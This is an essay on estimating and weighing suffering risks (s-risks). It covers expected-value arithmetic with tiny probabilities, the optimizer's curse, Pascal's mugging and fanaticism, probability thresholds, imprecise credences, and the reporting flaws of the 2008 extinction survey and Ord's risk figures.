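The expected harm is about 10,100 units, and 99% of it comes from the least likely rung. This is because the harm grows by a factor of a million at each step between rungs, while the probability falls by a factor of only 100 at the first step and 10,000 at the second.

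The total depends mainly on the probability of the largest event, which is the one people can judge least well. Doubling the probability of the smallest event adds only 0.01 units. But if the probability of the largest event is 1 in 10 billion instead of 1 in 100 million, the total drops to 200 units, and if it is 1 in a million, the total rises to about 1 million. Hardly anyone can tell these three probabilities apart by intuition. A new answer format and a list of rare events shifted the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction by more than the 10,000-fold gap between the highest and lowest of them.

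The result also depends on where the ladder stops. A fourth rung of 10^18 units, with a probability of 1 in 10 trillion, would contribute 100,000 units, about ten times the total from the first three rungs. To justify leaving it out, the estimator would have to argue that its probability is far below 1 in 100 trillion.

If the harm keeps growing faster than the probability shrinks, the products of probability and harm don't add up to a finite total. Wilkinson examines a related problem in *The unexpected value of the future*. If the expected value of the future is undefined, a person who ranks options only by expected total value can't rank any option above another. Wilkinson calls this implication seemingly absurd and considers replacing the decision rule. Whether anyone should act on a product of probability and harm is a separate question from how to calculate it.

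### Does most expected suffering lie in the worst cases?

The numbers in the three-rung ladder are invented, so they aren't evidence that real expected suffering is concentrated in the same way. Gloor argues that it probably is. He imagines that 10% of futures continue exactly as today, with all suffering confined to Earth, and that another 10% contain astronomical suffering. If the second kind is a million times as bad, making it one percentage point less likely prevents 100,000 times as much expected suffering as turning every future of the first kind into a paradise. Gloor considers futures that bad very rare, but in this example they would account for more expected suffering than the first kind unless their probability was 1 in 10 million or lower.

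He also tentatively suggests that the severity of s-risks may follow a power law, a pattern in which a few enormous events account for most of the harm. If so, a long period without a disaster is only weak reassurance, because the worst events are so rare that they may not occur in that time.

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Baumann (2021) is less convinced that it is. He makes the claim measurable by asking whether, for example, the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than 50% of expected suffering. He considers only the different states that civilization might reach, and sets aside uncertainty about facts such as the size of the universe, which could make almost any distribution look extreme.

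If the amount of suffering is the product of many independent factors, such as how far powerful groups cooperate and what they value, it will roughly follow a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Baumann considers this a plausible model. The answer then depends on the width of the curve, σ:

| σ | Ratio between the ends of the middle 95% of outcomes | Share of expected suffering in the worst 1% |
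|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 9% |
| 2 | 2,500 | 37% |
| 3 | 130,000 | 75% |

Baumann doesn't choose a value for σ. Looking at other kinds of harm, he finds that deaths in war are heavily concentrated in the worst wars, but that people concerned about crime or natural disasters don't think only about the most extreme cases. He concludes that a significant share of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. One of his reasons for moderation is that expected suffering might not differ by more than about six orders of magnitude between possible states of the world. This reason is weak, because σ = 3 gives a middle range of only about five orders of magnitude and already puts three quarters of the suffering in the worst 1%.

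His stronger point is practical: the worst scenarios may be so bad partly because nobody can do much to prevent them, in which case effort would achieve more elsewhere.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* adds that the worst 1% of outcomes may include many different scenarios. In a standard collection of American English texts, only 0.27% of the different words account for half of all the words used, but that is still 135 words. If 135 different scenarios made up half of expected suffering, a researcher who studied only the three most vivid ones would miss most of it. This argument is compatible with Gloor's claim that the worst cases dominate, but it undermines the inference that researchers should concentrate on one particular worst case.

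### Multiplying best guesses

Multiplying sensible best guesses for each component of harm can give the wrong expected value. Suppose each of the four components has a best guess of 1, but is equally likely to be 0.1, 1 or 10. The product of the best guesses is 1, but the average value of each component is 3.7. If the components vary independently, the average harm is therefore 3.7^4, or about 187. If all four always take the same value, the average harm is about 3,300.

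Some of the factors that determine the size of the harm are probably correlated. For example, a civilization that settles many planets could have more victims and would also find it harder to end an abuse everywhere at once.

The probability of an s-risk can also be correlated with its severity. Suppose there is a 10% chance that people settle space. If they do, an s-risk has a probability of 10% and a size of 1 million units. If they don't, it has a probability of 0.1% and a size of 1 unit. The overall probability is 1.09% and the average size across the two futures is about 100,000 units. Multiplying these gives about 1,090 units. The correct expected value is about 10,000 units, roughly nine times as much, because an s-risk is more likely in the future where it would also be larger.

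The correlation could instead be negative if people put more effort into preventing larger harms. In either case, the remedy is to multiply probability by harm within each future before averaging across futures.

### The optimizer's curse

Estimators usually compare many problems and choose the one with the highest expected harm, which exposes them to the same winner's curse as researchers looking for the most likely s-risk scenario. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) proved that the option with the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated, even if none of the individual estimates is biased. They called this the optimizer's curse.

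In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation (typical size) of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. If the true values are instead 1 apart, a decision-maker who chooses the option with the highest estimate picks the best one 73% of the time, and the estimate for the chosen option is on average 0.54 too high. The original paper gave this last figure as 0.22, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007 after finding a mistake in their simulation.

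The optimizer's curse gets worse with more options. With 30 equally good ones, the highest estimate is about 2 standard deviations too high, as Muehlhauser (2011) notes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. For s-risks, a typical error could easily be a factor of ten. If 30 equally serious risks were estimated with errors that large, the top-ranked one would typically look about 100 times as bad as it is.

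The noisiest estimates tend to be at the top and bottom of a ranking. Estimates for s-risks are noisier than those for malaria and factory farming, so a comparison of the three is likely to rank s-risks first or last more often than it should. Researchers who then study only the top-ranked problem will never notice equally serious problems that they underestimated.

### Pulling estimates towards a prior

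Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust every estimate towards a prior, which is what one would have believed before seeing that estimate. Less reliable estimates get larger adjustments. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, mentions a similar paper from a year after theirs that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the whole set of options helps to determine the prior.

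Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a similar case about donations. According to a reader's summary, *My notes on why we can’t take expected value estimates literally*, he concluded that any approach is flawed if it relies on rough estimates of expected value without preferring better-grounded ones.

In the simplest version, both the true values and the errors follow bell curves:

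adjusted value = prior + w × (estimate − prior), where w = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of true values and e is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the prior is 0 and s is 1:

| Estimate | Error (e) | Weight (w) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | About 1/100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | About 1 in 100 million | 0.0001 |

When the error grows in proportion to the estimate, a more extreme claim has a lower adjusted value. Karnofsky considered this kind of adjustment a general defence against arguments that seem intuitively wrong and have little evidence behind them.

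The main objection to a bell-curve prior is that it assumes an answer to the disputed question of whether very large values exist. With a standard deviation of 1, a true value of 10,000 is practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. If problems instead differ by factors, with a typical value of 1 and a standard deviation of a factor of ten, an estimate of 10,000 with an error of three orders of magnitude gets a weight of 1/10 on the logarithmic scale. The median rises from 1 to 2.5. The mean, which matters for expected value, nearly doubles from about 14 to 27, whereas the same estimate would have been dismissed under the first prior.

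A charity evaluator can choose a prior based on how well past projects worked, but s-risks have no such record. A prior based on how people treated animals before 1900 would have made factory farming look like a data error. A prior about charities also describes how much good people's actions do, so it is more useful for judging a plan to prevent an s-risk than for judging how bad the s-risk would be. Karnofsky himself thought proper adjustments were usually too difficult to formalise.

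Estimators can also accidentally adjust for the prior twice. If someone considered how unusual an s-risk would be before settling on 1 in 100 million, that credence already includes the prior. Only a raw result, such as a model's output, needs the adjustment.

A less formal alternative is cluster thinking, in which a person considers several perspectives and limits how much any one of them can affect the decision. A passage quoted in *The best cause will disappoint you* gives the example of a shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty. Under cluster thinking, that argument would get no more weight than an equally shaky argument for a factor of 10. This keeps the most extreme estimate from determining the decision, but it would also give too little weight to a warning about a harm that really was 100,000 times as large.

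### The two-envelope problem

Comparing an s-risk with extinction requires an exchange rate between suffering and happiness, because extinction removes future happiness as well as future suffering. When the right rate is uncertain, averaging over the possible rates can produce contradictory answers.

The problem takes its name from a puzzle about two envelopes, one containing twice as much money as the other. You open one and find $100. The other must contain $50 or $200, which average $125, so you should apparently switch. But the same reasoning would apply whichever envelope you had opened.

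Suppose you are evenly split between two moral views. On the first, a year of torment is as bad as a year of bliss is good. On the second, it is as bad as 1,000 years of bliss are good. You are considering a future with 100 years of bliss for every year of torment.

| Unit | Average exchange rate | Verdict on the future |
|---|---|---|
| One year of bliss | A year of torment is as bad as 500.5 years of bliss are good | Bad, because 100 is less than 500.5 |
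| One year of torment | A year of bliss offsets 0.5005 years of torment | Good, because 100 years of bliss offset about 50 years of torment |

The moral views and their probabilities are the same in both rows. Using bliss as the unit assumes that bliss is equally good under both views and only the badness of torment differs, while using torment as the unit assumes that torment is equally bad under both and only the value of bliss differs. We can't tell from the ratios alone which assumption is right.

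An estimator who measures an s-risk purely in suffering avoids this comparison, but the same problem arises with moral weights. Suppose a digital mind's suffering is equally likely to count as much as a hen's or a thousandth as much. If the hen is the unit, a digital mind counts as about half a hen on average. If the digital mind is the unit, a hen counts as about 500 digital minds on average, which makes each digital mind worth about 0.002 hens. The choice of unit therefore changes the estimated harm by a factor of about 250.

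If the uncertainty is purely factual, such as how many hours a day a system spends in pain, hours can serve as a common unit and the contradiction disappears. If the uncertainty is moral, the estimator can either defend a unit that every view values equally or work out the answer separately for each view. In the bliss and torment example, working it out separately gives a 50% credence that the future is good and 50% that it is bad.

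## Deciding how much weight a tiny probability deserves

In the three-rung ladder, an event with a probability of 1 in 100 million accounted for 99% of the expected suffering. Someone can accept that arithmetic and still doubt that a funder should act on it. Philosophers usually discuss this problem using a story about a robbery.

### Pascal's mugging

In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger stops the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley, then realises that the gun is at home. The mugger instead offers that if Pascal hands over his wallet, he will get back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, Pascal replies that the larger promise is much less believable.

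The mugger then claims to have magical powers from the Seventh Dimension, and asks Pascal how likely it is that they are real and will deliver on any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal hands over the wallet because the expected gain is 100 happy days, compared with the one he gives up.

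Pascal loses the argument when he gives a single probability that the mugger can keep any promise, however large. Until then, he lowers the probability as the offer grows. His answer commits him to a fixed minimum, so the mugger only has to offer a large enough reward.

The original version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), is closer to an s-risk because it involves a threat. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to simulate and kill a number of people far too large to write out in ordinary digits. Yudkowsky worries that a few symbols can name such a number, so adding victims barely complicates the claim. If simpler claims are more probable, the harm can then grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

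Paying follows from four premises:

1. The claim has a probability above zero, and this doesn't fall in proportion as the stakes rise.
2. Value has no limit. Pascal considers 2,000 happy days exactly twice as good as 1,000.
3. The best action is the one with the highest expected value, however small the probabilities involved.
4. Refusing doesn't bring an equal chance of an equally large benefit.

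Someone who rejects any one of these premises can keep the wallet. Karnofsky's adjustment towards a prior is a way of rejecting the first. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post rejected the fourth, arguing that paying is just as likely to cause the deaths as to prevent them, so the two possibilities cancel out. Another replied that people keep their word slightly more often than chance would predict, and with stakes this large, even a slight difference is enough to favour paying.

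The mugger's argument can be made without magic. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger instead uses research on existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, which Pascal's descendant can't dismiss as nonsense.

### Accepting fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that any sure outcome can be outweighed by a tiny chance of a large enough one. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it for harms as well as benefits. For every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse. A fanatic would therefore accept the certain torture of a billion people to remove a 1 in 10^30 chance of a sufficiently enormous s-risk.

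In one of Wilkinson's examples in *In defence of fanaticism*, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and certainly save a life, or spend it on research that has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. The research has the higher expected value even if the chance is 1 in 10^100. Wilkinson accepts that favouring the research in such cases feels wrong.

Wilkinson doesn't trust this intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. This is a fair reason to doubt both intuitions about a probability of 1 in 10^100 and anyone who claims to have a credence that small.

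Wilkinson's stronger argument is about what follows from refusing such gambles. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number, however large. If they would give up saving one life for that chance, but not saving 1,000, their preference reverses when every quantity in the choice grows by the same factor. If they would refuse however small the sure benefit, then somewhere between one in a billion and certainty there must be two almost identical probabilities where a trivial benefit at the higher one is at least as good as an astronomical benefit at the lower one. Wilkinson finds both results more absurd than fanaticism.

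### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every way of resolving the paradox has an implausible consequence. In their example, you are dying, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years but works with a probability of 99.9%. You accept. The devil then offers ten times as many years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and keeps offering swaps on the same terms.

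| Trades made | Years of happy life | Probability that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each trade looks like a bargain, yet after 50,000 of them you will almost certainly die that night. There are only three kinds of response:

- A **reckless** theory approves of the whole series. This is nearly the same thing as fanaticism.
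- A **timid** theory rejects at least one trade, so that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- A **non-transitive** theory approves of each trade but not of the series. It gives up the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The same chain works with suffering. A 99.9% chance of ten years of torment seems worse than one year for certain, a 99.8% chance of 100 years seems worse still, and so on. Someone who agrees at every step and accepts transitivity has to choose the certain year of torment over a chance of less than 1 in 10^21 of the last outcome in the chain.

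Recklessness causes further problems. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every prize is finite. Whatever prize a player wins, they would prefer to swap it for another go. So the gamble is better than each of its possible results, which is very hard to make sense of. Beckstead and Thomas build a similar gamble for any reckless theory, including ones that don't use expected value.

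They also show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit to any finite benefit, and the same problem arises for infinite harms. This would make most work on estimating s-risks pointless. Any chance that suffering could go on forever would outweigh every finite s-risk, so it would no longer matter whether 10 trillion farm-years had a probability of 1 in 2,500 or 1 in 2.5 million.

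### Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be

On the most natural timid theory, Pascal's second premise is false. If the total value of extra happy days approaches a ceiling, promising more of them soon adds almost no value to the mugger's offer.

This helps with s-risks only if there is also a limit to how bad things can get. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of such a limit, because another year of a bad life doesn't seem less bad when there have already been many. DiGiovanni describes a common view on which extra happy lives matter less and less as their number grows, but each extra miserable life is as bad as the last. A person with this view can refuse Bostrom's mugger, who promises a benefit, but still has to pay Yudkowsky's, who threatens harm.

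Suppose someone does set a limit on badness, and 10^20 years of torment comes very close to it. They have to choose between two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 10^20 years of torment | One hour and one second of misery |
| Option B | 10^80 years of torment | One hour of misery |

If the limit is close enough, they should choose B, because it saves one second of misery on tails and the additional torment on heads hardly counts. Beckstead and Thomas give a parallel example about happy lives, but the conclusion seems much harder to accept when suffering is at stake.

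A limit on how bad the universe can be rated also makes decisions depend on things nobody can affect. If distant galaxies already contain enough suffering to bring the universe near that limit, an s-risk here would barely change the rating, and preventing it would have little value. An estimator would need to know about those galaxies before deciding how much the Earth's future matters.

### Ignoring small probabilities

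The third premise is also false under another timid theory. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero regardless of the stakes, because those who don't will very probably end up poor and near death for nothing. He reasons that we live only once, and most of us won't face enough long shots for one to pay off.

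Wilkinson replies that the state of the world depends on countless people's decisions, so even fanatical choices produce good results if enough people make them. But at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, eight billion people would each have to make more than a million such choices before the expected number of successes reached one.

Defenders of a threshold disagree about where to put it. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, by the philosopher Petra Kosonen, lists three proposals, the highest of which is 200 billion times the lowest. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000 because it was the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, a risk that reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. Monton suggests about 1 in 2 quadrillion and thinks the threshold is partly up to each person.

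Whether a risk falls below a simple threshold also depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. The probability of extinction this century might be well above the threshold, but the probability of extinction in any particular hour would be far below it, so an estimator who assessed each hour separately would ignore the whole risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that no version of the approach can avoid this dependence.

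Under tail discounting, the decision-maker ranks all the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, except to break ties. Describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't affect how much they are discounted, because it doesn't change their order.

Kosonen points out that tail discounting probably wouldn't lead anyone to ignore human extinction, even if extinction were very unlikely, because better and worse futures are both likely enough to keep it out of the tails. The worst s-risks have no worse futures below them to keep them out of the tail. Tail discounting could therefore count extinction in full but ignore astronomical suffering entirely, even if both had the same tiny probability.

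Ignoring probabilities below a threshold can greatly reduce the estimate of expected harm, because much of that harm may come from the worst cases. In the three-rung ladder, Condorcet's threshold removes the top rung and reduces expected suffering from about 10,100 units to about 100.

A trader could also exploit people who use tail discounting by offering them a series of swaps that leaves them paying for something they could have kept for free. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore produces either fanatical verdicts of its own or circular preferences.

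### Are s-risks improbable enough for this to matter?

People who work on s-risks usually reply that the problem of Pascal's mugging doesn't apply to them. The Center for Reducing Suffering grants that ignoring extremely unlikely outcomes may be the only sane policy, but argues that s-risks are not that unlikely, mainly because they could come about in many ways. It admits that nobody can calculate the precise probability.

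The few published figures mostly support this. The next table compares the three thresholds with these figures and with the range implied by the forum commenter's ratio.

| Estimate | Above Buffon's threshold? | Above Condorcet's? | Above Monton's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aslaug's guess, 5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Highest figure from the commenter's ratio, 1 in 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest figure from the commenter's ratio, 1 in 200,000 | No | No | Yes |
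| Top rung of the invented ladder, 1 in 100 million | No | No | Yes |
| Pascal's mugger, 1 in 10 quadrillion | No | No | No |

The lowest s-risk figure derived from published estimates is 50 billion times as high as the probability Pascal gave that the mugger would keep his promise. Anyone who dismisses s-risks as a Pascal's mugging needs either a much lower estimate or a threshold for ignoring small probabilities that is much higher than Monton's.

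However, the reply works best for s-risks as a whole. The published figures are few and rough, and none is for the most extreme outcomes. If most of the expected harm comes from events a million times larger than the smallest s-risk, the relevant probability is the one for those events.

Another argument is that people already take small probabilities seriously. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that we routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. Wearing a seatbelt is one example, though it takes almost no effort. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, it doesn't follow that we should make arbitrarily large sacrifices at the same odds. A funder can spend a little on a one-in-a-million s-risk without being committed to spending everything on it.

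### What the threshold applies to

A decision about a fairly likely s-risk can still involve a tiny probability. Suppose a donor ignores any probability below 1 in 100 million and is considering giving $10,000 to research on near misses, in which a small error gives an AI the goal of causing suffering. The probabilities in this example are invented, except for the effect of spending, which follows an assumption in Kosonen's work on extinction that $1 billion of AI safety spending would cut the risk by 1%.

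| What the donor considers | Probability | Above 1 in 100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Any s-risk this century | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| An s-risk from a near miss | 1 in 100,000 | Yes |
| $1 billion of research prevents it | 1 in 10 million | Yes |
| This $10,000 prevents it | 1 in 1 trillion | No |

The donor can think the danger serious and the research worthwhile, and still conclude that their own donation has no value. *Summary*, an outline of Kosonen's paper on the subject, puts the effect of a $10,000 donation on the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in 10 billion, which would also fail this donor's test.

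A lower threshold has the same problem, but with smaller gifts. With the same figures, a gift of $5 has a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of preventing the s-risk, which is exactly Monton's threshold. A single gift of $10,000 would therefore count, but the same amount given as 2,500 gifts of $4 would not, because each gift's chance would be below the threshold.

Kosonen answers that people should consider what they can achieve together. She imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a million launchers, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting it. Firing them all would stop the asteroid with a probability of about 99.995%. But an operator who uses Buffon's threshold will see no point in firing, and if every operator reasons that way, nobody fires and everyone dies.

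A reader of the summary objected that a person who cares only about outcomes has no reason to use the collective probability, because that person controls one launcher and their choice doesn't make anyone else fire. For s-risks, it is also unclear who belongs to the collective. If donors only ever give $10 million to near-miss research, their joint chance of preventing the s-risk is 1 in a billion, which again fails the test.

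Pruss (2022) suggests applying the discount to a person's whole policy instead of each decision, because small chances add up. Someone who turns down a million independent one-in-a-million chances to prevent a disaster has probably missed at least one that would have worked. The approach is sensible for someone who makes many similar choices, but it doesn't help a person who donates once in a lifetime, because their policy covers only one decision.

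These examples count against using a probability threshold to decide whether an individual should act. Expected value gives a more consistent answer here, since 2,500 small gifts add up to the same as one large gift. But that consistency requires giving weight to probabilities as small as the one that persuaded Pascal to hand over his wallet.

### When no single number seems justified

Every position so far has assumed that the estimator has a single probability to multiply or ignore. Some philosophers think that when the evidence is this poor, a person should have an imprecise probability, meaning a range of credences with no best guess inside it. Someone might say that an s-risk this century has a probability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 and refuse to narrow the range. Buffon's threshold falls inside that range, so this person couldn't use it to decide whether to ignore the risk.

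Ranges matter most when an action could either raise or lower the risk. Suppose a foundation could fund research on making AI follow instructions. If the research mainly prevents people from losing control of AI, it spares an expected 200 billion victims. If it mainly gives malevolent people a better tool, it adds 100 billion. For the same money, the foundation could instead spare 10 billion farmed animals for certain.

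| Credence that the research helps | Expected victims spared by the research | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −40 billion | Animals |
| 50% | 50 billion | Research |
| 60% | 80 billion | Research |

A foundation with a credence of 50% should fund the research. If its credence is a range from 20% to 60%, the answer depends on its decision rule. One rule ranks an option above another only if it is better under every credence in the range. Neither option is, so the foundation may choose either. A more cautious rule compares the worst expected result of each option. At worst, the research is expected to add 40 billion victims and helping the animals is expected to spare 10 billion, so this rule favours helping the animals.

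The usual reply is that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice. The foundation has to do something with its money, and if it chooses the animals, it acts like someone whose credence is below about 37%. It might as well state that bound so others can criticise it.

This reply is right that someone must decide, but a single choice doesn't reveal a hidden credence. Suppose the research also spared an extra billion animals. A foundation that had considered the two options exactly equal would now prefer the research. One with a range from 20% to 60% would still have no ranking, so it is in a different state of mind. However, the first rule allows the foundation to swap the improved research for the animals and then swap the animals for the original research, which leaves it with a billion fewer animals spared than when it started.

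The range for the foundation's research was based on two effects that someone had identified. Cluelessness is the broader worry that we can't tell whether an action will make the distant future better or worse. Greaves distinguishes two kinds. In the first, the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Taking the bus instead of driving changes who meets whom, and eventually who is born, but we have no reason to expect more tyrants from one choice than the other. AI research is an example of the second kind, because there are specific reasons to think it will make the future better and specific reasons to think it will make it worse, with no obvious way to weigh them.

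Tarsney (2022) models the related problem that effects become harder to predict the further ahead we look. If people simply maximize expected value, working on the long-term future still looks better than helping people now. But on some plausible views of the world, that advantage depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. An action against an s-risk could therefore have only a tiny chance of success even if the s-risk itself is much more probable, because the action's effects would have to last long enough to matter.

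DiGiovanni offers two ways to reduce the problem. One is to look for states that would last a very long time once they began, such as control by an AI with fixed goals. The estimator then has to predict only which state the world will enter and which states are more prone to s-risks. The other is to put future people, who will know more, in a better position to prevent s-risks, for example by promoting norms against risking immense suffering. Both approaches still depend on knowing which changes help.

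In later work, DiGiovanni is more pessimistic because of unawareness, meaning that we haven't thought of many possible outcomes. An estimator can give a wide range for a known side effect of AI research, but can't sensibly weigh effects that nobody has described. DiGiovanni argues that this may leave someone who cares impartially about everyone's welfare with no grounds for preferring one action to another. If so, the problem also applies to the option in the example that is certain to spare 10 billion animals, because sparing them would also have effects centuries from now.

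### How the moral view changes the answer

On some moral views, enough happiness can outweigh an s-risk, in which case the exact probability of the s-risk may not affect the decision. Suppose that if humanity survives, the future will contain either 1,000 units of happiness or, if the s-risk occurs, 10,000 units of suffering. The table gives the expected value of survival using the estimates of the two experts who disagreed by a factor of a thousand.

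| Weight of suffering | S-risk probability 1 in 1,000 | S-risk probability 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as happiness | +989 | +1,000 |
| 1,000 times as much | −9,001 | +990 |
| No amount of happiness can offset it | Negative | Negative |

Someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally will want humanity to survive whichever expert is right. But if they give suffering 1,000 times as much weight as happiness, whether they should want humanity to survive depends on which expert is right, because the answer changes at an s-risk probability of about 1 in 10,000.

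In the bottom row, the probability again makes no difference. A person with this view who refuses to ignore small probabilities would consider the future bad even if an s-risk were as unlikely as the mugger's magic. This is fanaticism about suffering, and it doesn't require the harm to be enormous. If the same person adopts a threshold and the s-risk falls below it, they would instead judge the future entirely positive.

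Preventing s-risks is still a good idea in every row of the table, but their probability affects how it compares with other work. DiGiovanni notes that the low probability of the worst s-risks is a reason to give them lower priority mainly if one expects the future to be very good. In the table's top row, eliminating the s-risk is worth about 11 units if the first expert is right and about a thousandth of that if the second is. Raising humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point is worth slightly less than 11 units.

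DiGiovanni suggests that people who are unsure which moral view is correct should favour actions that look good on most views. Nearly every view counts severe suffering as bad, but views differ about what is good. People could instead weight each view by their credence in it and maximize the expected result, but that reintroduces the problem of Pascal's mugging. Beckstead and Thomas argue that anyone who maximizes in this way, and has any credence in a reckless theory, will have to be reckless too.

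## Reporting the estimate

Most people who use an estimate did not help make it, and many see only a single figure quoted in someone else's article. The best-documented example of what can go wrong is an estimate of the probability of human extinction.

### The 19% figure

In an informal questionnaire at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, participants gave their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported a median of 19% for human extinction. The questions didn't cover astronomical suffering, though several respondents named a totalitarian world government as a further risk.

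Sandberg and Bostrom told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They thought cognitive biases had probably affected the answers. They also excluded blank responses, although some people may have skipped a question because they considered the event impossible.

They didn't say how many people answered. According to Convergence Analysis, an appendix to Beard and colleagues' review gives the number as 13. If all 13 answered the question about extinction, the median was the seventh-highest guess. Even if they were a random sample of experts, a 90% confidence interval for the median of all experts would run from the fourth-lowest answer to the fourth-highest. If another six people had left the question blank to mean zero, counting them would have lowered the median to the fourth-lowest of the 13 answers.

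People kept citing the figure anyway. In 2020, Aird guessed that most readers of his post announcing the database had seen the survey's estimates, which had plausibly influenced his own choice of career. Three 80,000 Hours articles referred to the estimates, and Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still included the survey's table in October 2021, along with the "grain of salt" warning. Aird's first explanation was that people had very little else to cite.

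A widely seen estimate can start an information cascade, in which later estimates follow earlier ones, as in titotal's example of the prominent thinker. Suppose Priya and Tom would each have put the risk of extinction at 1%. Priya reads the survey's 19%, averages it with her own estimate, and publishes 10%. Tom reads both figures, averages them to 14.5%, averages that with his own estimate, and publishes about 8%. The median of the three published figures is 10%, but it would have been 1% if Priya and Tom had never seen the survey.

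In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6, or 17%. That is close to the survey's 19%, although his figure also covers catastrophes without extinction. Both figures could be about right, or the earlier one could have influenced the later one, and readers can't tell which from the numbers alone.

In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird recommends that people share their "independent impressions", meaning what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions. An s-risk survey could ask for both an independent impression and a final estimate, and report how many respondents had already seen a published figure.

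### What a report should contain

The 2008 report was better than its reputation in some ways. The table compares it with what a reader needs to know.

| A usable report gives | The 2008 report |
|---|---|
| The exact event and time horizon | Human extinction before 2100 |
| The conditions assumed, such as future efforts at prevention | Missing |
| Who answered, and how the organisers recruited them | Conference participants, with no number or response rate |
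| The question wording and answer format | Only a summary of the question |
| The full distribution of answers as well as a summary figure | Medians, and a plot of individual answers |
| The rule for combining answers | The median, leaving out blanks |
| The main reasons for high and low answers | Missing |
| What would change the figure | Missing |
| The size of the harm, separately from its probability | Separate estimates for a million deaths, a billion deaths and extinction |

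The mean and median of the same set of s-risk estimates may differ by a factor of twenty or more. Readers who know the averaging rule but not the individual answers can't recalculate the result with a different rule. They also can't tell whether an average of 1% reflects general agreement or a split between people who say 5% and people who say almost zero.

A report should give probability and harm separately because very different estimates can have the same product. An expected 10^12 victims could mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10^15 victims or a near certainty of 10^12. A reader who ignores probabilities below 1 in 100, or who thinks 10^15 victims is impossible, would react very differently to the two estimates. The simplest solution is to report a probability for each level of severity.

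### Three current practices

Ord gives a single figure for the chance that each risk causes existential catastrophe over the next century, such as 1 in 10 for "unaligned artificial intelligence" and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. He says the figures are meant only to show the right order of magnitude, and that "each could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower".

Single figures make it easy to rank risks and find disagreements. A reader who considers nuclear war more dangerous than AI can see at once that Ord rates the risk from AI a hundred times higher. But Aird thinks that a factor of three is surprisingly precise for this subject, and that even ten years of study might leave a person unsure about the order of magnitude. One commenter replied that being right to within a factor of three and having the right order of magnitude amount to the same claim. The power of ten nearest to the true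 value is always within a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten) of it.

Aird also couldn't tell exactly which event the 1 in 10 refers to. It might cover only AI systems that pursue their own goals, or also systems that obey a malicious owner, make catastrophic mistakes, or destabilise nuclear strategy. Someone estimating agential s-risks would particularly want to know whether it includes systems that obey a malicious owner. They would have a similar problem with Ord's 1 in 50 for "other" risks from human activity, which combines dystopias with nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

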